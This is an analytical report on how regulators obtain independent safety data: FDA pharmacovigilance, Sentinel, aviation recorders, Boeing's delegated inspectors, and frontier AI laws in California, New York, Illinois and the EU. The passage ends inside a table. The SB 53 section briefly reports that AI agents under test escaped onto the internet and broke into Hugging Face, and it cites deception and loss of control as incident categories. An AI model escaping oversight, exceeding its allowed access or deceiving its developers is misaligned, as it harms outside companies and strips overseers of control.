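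Publishing the letters is an improvement, since outsiders previously had to request them under freedom of information law, but they are a poor replacement for the meetings. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told KFF Health News that outsiders can comment at a meeting before the FDA decides, while a letter only explains the decision afterwards. Rejection letters also don't cover doubtful drugs that the FDA approves. The agency posts its staff's reviews of those drugs, but only after the decision.

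The FDA also accepts fewer trials per drug than it used to. Ramachandran, a Yale physician who studies the agency, told a Senate committee that two-thirds of new drugs approved in 2024 rested on a single main trial, up from less than a third in 2011. In early 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that one such trial, together with supporting evidence, would become the default basis for approval.

Of the 1,000 imaginary drugs in the discussion of Aduhelm's split result, 100 work. If the FDA requires success in two trials out of two, it approves 64 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. If it requires only one trial, it approves 80 working drugs and about 23 useless ones. Patients then gain 16 more working drugs, but more than a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing.

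The FDA could remove most of the risk of a lucky result by demanding much stronger evidence from the single trial, but this would not protect against bad data. When inspectors found serious violations at half the sites they visited in one rivaroxaban trial, the FDA was able to set that trial aside and rely on the sponsor's others.

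## Safety data collected after approval

Even an honest, well-run trial is usually too small to reveal a rare harm. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, the chance of at least one such death in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people is 26 per cent (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰). If a million people take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them. Of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety communication, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*. The median delay after approval was 4.2 years.

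Data from ordinary use can reveal such harms, and someone other than the company can collect it. An independent data channel is a source of safety data that the regulated company neither produces nor filters. The FDA's largest such channel exists mainly because of a painkiller.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as a painkiller that was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Its VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with one of those drugs, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the gut, but 0.5 per cent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

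Merck gave the FDA these results in June 2000. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that the trial's researchers suggested naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does. To explain the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But there were only about two dozen heart attacks in the trial, so chance could have exaggerated the gap.

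According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, outside scientists urged the FDA to ask for another safety trial, but the agency did not. It also could not simply order Merck to change the label, and the new warning appeared only in April 2002.

The decisive evidence came from another Merck trial, APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel and this time compared it with a placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* reports that, among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

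By then David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues had found the same danger without Merck's data, using the records of about 1.4 million members of the health plan Kaiser Permanente in California. In the *Lancet* in 2005, they reported that patients on Vioxx had 59 per cent higher odds of serious heart disease than patients on a rival drug, celecoxib. At high doses the odds were more than three times as high. They also found that naproxen gave no protection. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, a rough figure because they reached it by applying the risks in Merck's trials to national use.

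*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) used British health records to reconstruct when the extra risk could have been detected. It became statistically clear only in the drug's third year on the market, well before its withdrawal but later than in the VIGOR trial.

In November 2004 Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. Congress responded with the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which let the agency require safety studies and label changes after approval. Congress also ordered the FDA to build a system to actively search the health records of at least 100 million people for signs of harm.

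### Adverse event reports

Before that law, the FDA relied mainly on people reporting problems to it, and it still collects these reports. Doctors and patients may report suspected side effects, while manufacturers must report those they learn about. The database held 32.8 million reports in March 2026, when the FDA opened a new public website for searching them (Lakhan, 2026, *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*). About 2.9 million reports involved a death.

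Reviewers cannot read every report closely, so they look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one kind of harm. Suppose the database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure makes up 5 per cent of the new drug's reports and 0.5 per cent of the reports for other drugs. Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. A common rule of thumb flags a ratio of at least 2 when there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The FDA uses a more cautious version that moves ratios based on few reports closer to 1.

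A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure ten times as likely. Nobody knows how many people took the drug without trouble, so the 50 cases might come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. The ratio also depends on reports of other problems. If lawyers advertise for clients with rashes and 4,000 patients file reports as a result, liver failure falls to 1 per cent of the drug's reports and the ratio falls to 2, although the danger to the liver has not changed.

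These reports work best for harms that are rare and unusual enough to make a doctor suspect the drug. The heart attacks Vioxx caused were harder to detect this way because many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, and few doctors would have blamed a painkiller.

The reports are also only partly independent of the industry. By the FDA's counts, more than nine in ten reach it through manufacturers. A patient or doctor typically contacts the company, whose staff write up the case, classify it and send it to the FDA. They have 15 days to do so if the event is serious and not already on the label. In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Paul Ma and two colleagues examined 1.6 million such reports and found that companies had missed the deadline for about 10 per cent of them, and slightly more often when the patient had died. The new website obscures the companies' role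 because, as Lakhan points out, it counts manufacturers' submissions under health professionals.

### How Sentinel works

The system that Congress ordered is called Sentinel. The FDA ran a pilot, Mini-Sentinel, before launching the full version in 2016. Sentinel uses records that insurers and health systems already keep, mostly to pay bills. The FDA lists Aetna, Humana and several Kaiser Permanente organisations among the partners, and the system also includes Medicare and Medicaid data.

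Each partner converts its records into a common format, so that a hospital stay or a prescription looks the same in every dataset. When the FDA has a question, the coordinating centre at Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute writes a program to answer it and sends the program to the partners. They run it on their own machines and return only summary results, such as the number of new users of a drug and how many had a heart attack. The centre combines these results for the FDA. Patients' records normally stay with the partner, which protects privacy and makes insurers more willing to take part.

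In October 2025 the FDA's Sentinel system was receiving new data on 138.7 million people and held 1.5 billion person-years of records, according to the Sentinel Initiative (2025). Unlike the adverse event database, these records include people who took a drug and were not harmed, so the FDA can calculate the rate of harm among the drug's users.

### Dabigatran and bleeding

The difference mattered soon after the FDA approved dabigatran (Pradaxa), a blood thinner, in October 2010. According to NEJM Clinician, the agency received so many reports of bleeding that it issued a warning in December 2011. All blood thinners cause bleeding, so the useful question was whether dabigatran caused more than warfarin, the older drug it was replacing.

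The FDA asked the Mini-Sentinel partners to count bleeds in the gut and the brain among new users of each drug, up to the end of 2011. For every 100,000 days of treatment, there were 1.6 gut bleeds on dabigatran and 3.5 on warfarin, or about 6 and 13 patients in every 1,000 over a year. Brain bleeds were also rarer on dabigatran, at 0.8 per 100,000 days against 2.4 on warfarin. The reports were probably misleading because doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and rarely bothered to report it, but were more likely to report a bleed on a new drug.

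But the first query did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. Suppose two drugs are equally safe, and that each year 5 in 1,000 younger patients and 20 in 1,000 older ones bleed. If 80 per cent of the new drug's users are younger but only 40 per cent of the old drug's are, there will be 8 bleeds per 1,000 patients on the new drug and 14 on the old one. This problem, called confounding, affects any study in which doctors choose who gets which drug.

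The FDA therefore ran a larger study outside Sentinel, using Medicare records. The study, *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients Treated With Dabigatran* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015), matched patients on age, illnesses and other characteristics. Gut bleeding was more common on dabigatran, but strokes caused by clots were 20 per cent less common and deaths 14 per cent less common. A smaller Medicare study, described in I.M. Matters' *Greater bleeding risk with dabigatran than warfarin in Medicare patients* (2014), found a bigger increase in gut bleeding. A later Sentinel study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, matched 25,289 pairs of patients and found no difference in bleeding outside the skull.

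| | Gut bleeding on dabigatran, compared with warfarin | Brain bleeding on dabigatran, compared with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| First Sentinel query (unadjusted) | 54% lower | 67% lower |
| FDA's Medicare study | 28% higher | 66% lower |
| Smaller Medicare study | 85% higher | 68% lower |
| Later Sentinel study | No difference (all bleeds outside the skull) | Lower |

The studies agree that dabigatran causes fewer brain bleeds, the most dangerous kind. Sentinel corrected a false alarm about the drug as a whole, but its first, quick query probably understated the risk of gut bleeding in older patients. The FDA suggested that the studies might disagree about gut bleeding because their patients differed in age, according to Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show*. This is plausible, since the drug's main pre-approval trial had also found more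 gut bleeding at the usual dose.

### Questions Sentinel cannot answer

Before ordering a company to study a serious risk after approval, the FDA must by law decide whether adverse event reports and its Sentinel system would be sufficient. If Sentinel is sufficient, the FDA does the study itself. Otherwise the company usually does it, and the agency again relies on industry-supplied data.

The FDA judged the Sentinel System insufficient for 197 (60 per cent) of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, according to slides from the Sentinel System (2024). That left 133 for Sentinel to evaluate, and Maro, Nguyen and colleagues reported that the FDA had reached a regulatory decision on 54 of them by the end of the period. These concerns are not a random sample of drug risks, because the FDA records the reasons for an insufficiency mainly when it is about to order a company study.

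The usual obstacle is that insurers' records lack clinical detail. A bill shows that a patient had a scan, but often not what the doctor saw on it. The records may also omit drugs bought without a prescription and deaths outside hospital. The FDA has linked bills to doctors' electronic notes for more than 25 million people, which should help.

The data also arrive late. In October 2025, Sentinel's Medicaid records stopped at 2021, and its other records for 2024, and possibly 2023, were incomplete. A drug may be on sale for years before enough people have taken it and their records have reached Sentinel.

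### How often Sentinel changes a decision

Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), written with the FDA, covers 86 studies from 2022 to 2024, which contributed to four label changes and one product's withdrawal. From 17 others, the FDA concluded that it did not need to act. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies, reports 12 label changes and one withdrawal from 784 analyses since 2016. These figures understate Sentinel's influence, because one study can involve many analyses and some analyses only count how many people use a drug.

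A study that finds no problem can also be useful. When a pregnancy register suggested that the wakefulness drugs modafinil and armodafinil might cause heart defects in babies, Sentinel's much larger dataset showed no link. Sentinel also helped the FDA drop a burdensome blood-testing programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, in 2025.

Sentinel has been much better at testing suspected drug risks than at identifying new ones. In one case, a published report described a baby with dangerously low blood sugar after treatment with a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened in children, combined the results with other evidence and changed the labels of all beta-blockers. Sentinel could not have prompted that inquiry on its own, because nobody had used it to look for this risk.

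The FDA now also scans Sentinel for harms it did not already suspect. By December 2025 it had done this for eight products. It investigated alerts from two of the scans and closed both after a preliminary review. Other systems have a similar record. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* cites a review of more than 2,400 drug safety signals between 1986 and 2019, which found that only 2.9 per cent were based on epidemiological data. Most of those studies were done to check a suspicion from elsewhere. The first suspicion therefore still often comes from an adverse event report, which has usually passed through the manufacturer.

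### Sentinel's funding and its future

Sentinel costs little compared with drug trials. The contract awarded in 2019 was worth up to $220 million over five years, according to Harvard Medical School. Part of the money comes from fees that drug companies pay the FDA, so the industry has a say in the system's budget even though it does not hold the data.

When the FDA and the companies negotiated the next round of fees in late 2025, the companies asked for more access to Sentinel's data and more explanation of why the agency so often found it insufficient. They have a reason to want Sentinel used more, because each study done through Sentinel is one that a sponsor does not have to run. They also argued that fees should supplement taxpayers' money, not replace it. The FDA asked only for enough money to maintain the system. At an FDA meeting in April 2026, consumer groups called for independent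 researchers to have access to data as well.

The FDA plans to replace the current network with a central platform, Sentinel 3.0, on which its own staff could run analyses directly. This should make studies faster, but insurers would have to give up some of the control that made the original design attractive to them. Harvard Pilgrim is running the existing system under a temporary contract, which the FDA's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) values at $23.5 million to $31.6 million. The contract can last until September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in the same month unless Congress renews it.

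### Flight recorders and confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has had independent sources of safety data for longer. Airliners carry recorders that store what the aircraft did and what the crew said, and regulations specify what they must capture. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board reads the recorders. The board is independent of the FAA and cannot write rules or fine anyone, so it has no earlier approval to defend. It depends on manufacturers for expertise and lets their engineers help gather the facts, but its own staff and members decide the cause.

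Investigators got their first clear evidence about MCAS from flight recorders. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators published data showing that the aircraft's nose was repeatedly pushed down. Boeing could not have kept this data from the FAA, but the agency still let the 737 MAX fly.

Flight recorders are most useful after an accident, but pilots and controllers can report near misses beforehand. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misread an approach to Dulles airport. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

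The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the job to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA staff read each report, remove the names and publish the lessons in a searchable database. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. For other unintentional violations, the FAA generally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

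As with reports about drugs, people choose whether to file these reports, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The reports also depend on what the reporter knows. Pilots could not have named MCAS in a report before the Lion Air crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. In November 2018, after pilots had learned of MCAS, a 737 MAX captain complained to NASA that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The complaint reached the database without passing through Boeing or the FAA, but regulators did not ground the aircraft in response.

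### What an independent data channel needs

An independent channel needs data on many users of a product, because a few cases are weak evidence. Suppose a harm normally affects 1 person in 10,000 and a product doubles the risk. Among 10,000 users, an analyst would expect one case without the product's effect and two with it, a difference that chance often produces. Among 200,000 users, the analyst would expect 20 cases without the effect and about 40 with it, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. When the FDA first scanned Sentinel for unexpected harms, it chose drugs with at least 25,000 new users. This approach doesn't work for bank failures because they are too rare.

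Somebody must also be able to identify the harm and connect it to the product. A crash is obvious, and a hospital will record a heart attack even if nobody suspects the patient's painkiller. But a drug that does not work leaves no injury to report. Doctors expect people with Alzheimer's disease to get worse, so neither adverse event reports nor insurers' bills would have shown whether Aduhelm slowed their decline.

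Finally, someone other than the maker must keep the records, preferably for their own purposes. An insurer records a hospital stay because it has to pay for it, whichever company made the patient's drugs. The adverse event database only partly meets this condition, because manufacturers handle most reports before the FDA sees them. AI incident reports have the same problem when the developer holds the only full record of what its model did.

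## Surveys and reforms: delegation in aviation since the crashes

Flight recorders and pilots' reports mostly reveal faults once an aircraft is in service. Before then, the FAA relies partly on the Boeing employees who make findings on its behalf, so it matters whether they feel free to decide against their employer.

### What Boeing's authorised staff reported

In November 2016, at the height of certification work on the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed members of its ODA unit. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Transportation Committee. More than 520 people replied, and 39 per cent believed they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. They cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion from acting both for the FAA and as Boeing's own experts. According to DeFazio and Larsen, 29 per cent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

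The main figure is harder to interpret because the question, as Bloomberg described it, was about "potential undue pressure", which could include an impatient email about a deadline. The survey also covered staff working on several airliners, not just the 737 MAX. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed that 97 per cent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but employees who know how to report it can still be afraid to do so.

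The international review team counted about 1,500 people in the unit. If Boeing sent the survey to all of them, only about a third replied. But even if none of those who didn't reply had felt any pressure, more than one in eight people in the unit had.

Boeing surveyed about 1,000 members of the unit in 2019 and again in 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

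| Boeing survey | Replies | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Over 520 | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | About 600 (60%) | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | About 710 (71%) | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Some of the improvement in 2022 may come from a change in the questions. Boeing ran the earlier surveys, but an outside firm ran the 2022 one and worked with the FAA on what to ask. Still, 49 per cent of respondents in 2022 thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and 6 per cent thought it was getting worse. Fear of retaliation fell less than reported interference did, and almost a quarter of respondents still feared retaliation.

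FAA employees also described pressure in a 2019 survey of the agency's aviation safety staff by the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* reported that 25 per cent of the 7,000 recipients replied, and that respondents felt pressure to accommodate industry at the expense of safety. David Shepardson of Reuters quoted one comment that it was "a challenge to be an equal match with Boeing" in meetings. Because three-quarters of the recipients did not reply, the survey cannot show how common these views were.

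The surveys do not show whether pressure changed any safety decisions, because an engineer may feel pressed and still refuse to sign, and one who gave way may not think of it as pressure. To find out, someone would have to re-examine a sample of findings without knowing which engineers had complained. But the surveys are a good reason for the FAA not to be reassured by a low number of formal complaints, because frightened staff will not make them.

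### The expert panel's interviews

A panel of experts examined Boeing's ODA unit more closely in 2023 and early 2024. Its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, draws on more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The panel also analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two trade unions had already carried out, rather than running its own.

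Boeing had by then moved management of the unit away from its design engineers and business divisions. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still affect a member's salary and chances of being laid off. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and in practice still reported to the old ones. Each engineer's company supervisor could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

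Boeing had an online system for reporting concerns confidentially, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not always record the concerns. In some cases, a manager could investigate a complaint from within their own chain of command. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the reforms to the unit were working, Boeing did not provide any.

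The panel also calculated that product safety accounted for about 4 per cent of Boeing's annual bonus award for 2022. The bonus therefore gave executives little extra reward for improving safety. This does not show that they neglected it, since they would lose far more than a bonus if a plane crashed.

Interviews can explain better than a questionnaire how pressure works, but they have some of the same weaknesses. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some of the interviewees, and several panel members worked for the FAA, including the manager of an office that oversaw Boeing. The panel still criticised the agency. FAA employees described cases in which their managers had reached agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and members of Boeing's unit, without consulting either. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report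 on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress had ordered the panel's review in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which also changed the rules on delegation. Several of the act's provisions respond to what went wrong with MCAS.

The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. They must describe how the system can fail, report any failure they conclude would be hazardous or catastrophic, and update the FAA when the design changes. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to report its "catastrophic" simulator result. But a manufacturer could still miss a danger, or describe a new system as a minor change to an old one.

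Congress also limited what the FAA may delegate. For a critical design feature, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before letting company employees make the compliance findings. This rule would have required the FAA to examine Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots, but only reviewers who knew enough to doubt the agency's own guidance would have questioned it. The Act therefore also told the agency to build its expertise in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines.

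At the largest manufacturers, the FAA must now approve the individual members of an ODA unit and assign advisers whom the members can contact directly. The head of Boeing's unit told Aviation Week that every member had a named contact at the agency. This lets an engineer report bad news to the FAA even if a manager does not want to pass it on. However, the expert panel heard that some FAA employees had used these relationships to ask about matters outside the members' delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers.

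The Act made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a member's work for the FAA, and allowed the agency to fine offenders. It also gave employees of manufacturers and their suppliers the legal protection from retaliation that airline workers already had. An employee who loses a job may receive compensation under this protection, but it is harder to apply to a poor appraisal or a missed promotion because a manager can usually offer another explanation.

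### How the FAA handled complaints of interference

*FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, examined the interference rules. The FAA did not issue instructions for carrying them out until September 2022, and Boeing took another nine months to publish a revised manual that the FAA would accept. Before then, Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation of interference. Afterwards it reported allegations within seven days, but often left out details the FAA needed to judge whether the company had investigated properly.

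The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 allegations Boeing had reported, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. In September 2023 the agency added a second layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended its own time limit from 30 days to 75.

The number of allegations also looks low compared with the survey results. In one 2022 questionnaire alone, about 100 respondents reported interference. The two figures cover different periods, and several people may have described the same incident, but the gap is what one would expect if many staff did not make formal complaints.

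Fines are unlikely to make up for slow investigations. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure at its 787 factory in South Carolina. A 10 per cent chance of paying such a fine would deter only interference that gains the company less than $120,000, which is a small sum for an airliner manufacturer.

### The door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after the repair shows it closed again, with bolts missing from the three visible bolt positions.

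The approved design included the bolts, so their absence was a failure of production rather than design. The accident therefore does not show that the Act's rules on disclosing and delegating new designs had failed. It is a better test of whether FAA employees can prevent accidents by taking over a check from the company. Since November 2019 the FAA had issued every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself, so its own staff would have approved this aircraft. An inspector making the final check would have had little chance of noticing that the bolts were missing, because the cabin wall covers the place where they go.

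The FAA therefore needed to catch the problem earlier, on the factory floor. It had done more than 300 audits there and at Boeing's suppliers in three years, far above the required minimum of 54. But DOT OIG found that inspectors largely chose what to look at, usually worked weekday day shifts, and kept no full record of which processes they had covered. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which happen only outside those shifts. At the 737 factory, inspectors recorded 107 breaches of the rules on inspection and testing but classed only three as systemic, the category that would have required Boeing to find the root cause.

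In some respects the FAA made too little use of industry-supplied data. Boeing recorded which areas and shifts at its 787 factory had produced work that had to be redone. FAA inspectors assessing risks there did not ask for these records, and no rule required them to. Boeing itself had disclosed about 63 per cent of nearly 1,100 breaches that the FAA handled over three years. A company can avoid penalties by promptly reporting and correcting a breach, but it has less reason to report one that the FAA is unlikely to find.

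Five months before the accident, FAA managers had proposed letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said the quality of the aircraft had steadily improved. But in the agency's data on the 737, the average number of problems per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or almost three over the 32 months to July 2023. Inspectors may have become more thorough, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. The managers also did not know about the open allegations of interference, and the FAA could not produce criteria for deciding when Boeing should get its authority back.

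After the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

### Boeing and the FAA take turns

On 29 September 2025 the FAA let Boeing's unit resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. The door-plug failure supports this argument, since the mistake happened well before the final check.

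The arrangement also allowed a comparison between Boeing's staff and the FAA's. The aircraft came off the same production lines only days apart, so if Boeing's staff had been much more lenient, they should have recorded noticeably fewer problems. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that the two groups had made "comparable production quality findings" over eight months. It gave Boeing back the authority to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July.

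This is useful evidence that Boeing's staff can carry out the final check about as strictly as the FAA's. It would be stronger if the FAA had published how many aircraft each side inspected and how many problems each found. The agency had agreed to set measurable criteria for returning the authority by 30 September 2025, according to a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website. But neither of its announcements stated criteria, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have led it to refuse to return the authority.

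Both sides also knew whose turn it was to inspect. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to do well. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) described regaining the regulator's trust as crucial to the company's plans to build and deliver more aircraft. Boeing's inspectors may have been stricter, and its managers more careful not to pressure them, than they will be when nobody is comparing results. The FAA could guard against this by re-inspecting a few of the aircraft Boeing has just approved, without warning, as in the Gujarat checks.

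The comparison also measures common problems better than rare ones. Suppose that 1 aircraft in 500 has a fault as serious as the missing bolts, and that the two sides inspect 300 aircraft between them. There is a 55 per cent chance (0.998³⁰⁰) that none of the 300 has such a fault, and a careful inspector and a careless one would then agree. They would also agree if an aircraft had the fault but neither of them could see it.

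Returning the authority could also bring back an old source of pressure. Before 2019, when Boeing's unit made the final check, the company could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, even when delivery was close and the inspector had little time. The FAA ended this by scheduling its own inspections. In 2023, some FAA managers argued that they could not know whether Boeing had solved the problem until its employees were doing the work again. That is a fair argument for a trial, but a weaker one for ending a trial.

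None of this shows whether Boeing would be honest about a new design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft is safe to fly and matches a design the FAA has already approved. In 2018, an inspector comparing a new 737 MAX with its approved design would have had no reason to object to MCAS, because it was part of that design. Inspectors can also check a finished aircraft directly, whereas the FAA may need years of a manufacturer's analyses and tests to understand a new flight-control system.

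### A second regulator

Foreign regulators are another check on both the FAA and the manufacturer. In March 2019, some of them grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. They acted on less evidence and turned out to be right. The FAA waited until satellite data and wreckage from the Ethiopian crash pointed to a common cause.

The FAA then reviewed Boeing's changes to MCAS without delegating any of the findings. The FAA (2020) reported that more than 40 of its staff worked on the review full time, for over 60,000 hours in total. Boeing made MCAS compare both angle-of-attack sensors, limited how far it could move the stabilizer and stopped it from activating repeatedly. The review also found a very unlikely computer fault that would have required a quick response from the pilots, and Boeing added a monitor to shut down any false commands it caused.

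By November 2020 Europe's regulator was satisfied with this work and preparing to lift its ban, according to Fortune (2020). When it cleared the aircraft in January 2021, it added conditions of its own. If a faulty sensor set off the stall warning that shakes the control column, pilots were allowed to switch the warning off. The regulator also temporarily barred them from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. It had also pressed Boeing to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other instruments. Canada also gave pilots a procedure for disabling the false warning.

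The stall-warning procedures dealt with the demands an emergency places on a crew, which Boeing and the FAA had misjudged the first time. A second regulator is well placed to catch such mistakes because it can draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, as European and American regulators did over Aduhelm.

Review by several regulators is much less useful against concealment. All the authorities reviewed the same data from Boeing, and even the FAA ran only about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, while analysing more than 4,000 hours of the company's. A European regulator that received only the misleading description of MCAS that Boeing employees agreed on in 2013 would have had little reason to question it.

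## What governments are told about frontier AI and who checks it

The foreign regulators that reviewed the 737 MAX could keep it grounded until they were satisfied. No American law requires a frontier AI developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. Three states have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government asks for early access to new models, but developers may refuse. The European Union can demand information and test models itself.

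### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The text published as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

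When a developer releases a model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Because a model can also be dangerous while only its developer is using it, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.law).

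The developer produces all of this information, and SB 53 does not require an independent audit. The developer also writes the framework that the state holds it to. A developer can be fined for breaking its framework, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, so a vague framework carries less legal risk than a precise one.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer with sales of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. Several violations would cost it more, and so might damage to its reputation, but the fine alone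 is a weak deterrent.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but legislators narrowed the term so that some categories cover only incidents that cause actual harm. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a loss of control counts if it results in death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it increases catastrophic risk. This definition could exclude serious warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was reported hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in probably depended on whether the agents' deception increased catastrophic risk.

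### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers developers with revenue above $500 million, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. The law closely follows the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its reporting deadline is also 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to a summary by Illinois Senate Republicans (2026).

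Illinois goes further than California and New York, which generally rely on developers' own accounts of their compliance (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also includes rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). But auditing a company's compliance is not the same as retesting its models, and the developer hires the auditor, just as Gujarat's plants hired theirs before the reform.

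The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. Its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026). It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

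| | What the developer supplies | Who may check it | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (2026) | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | Attorney general, when enforcing the law | Up to $1 million per violation |
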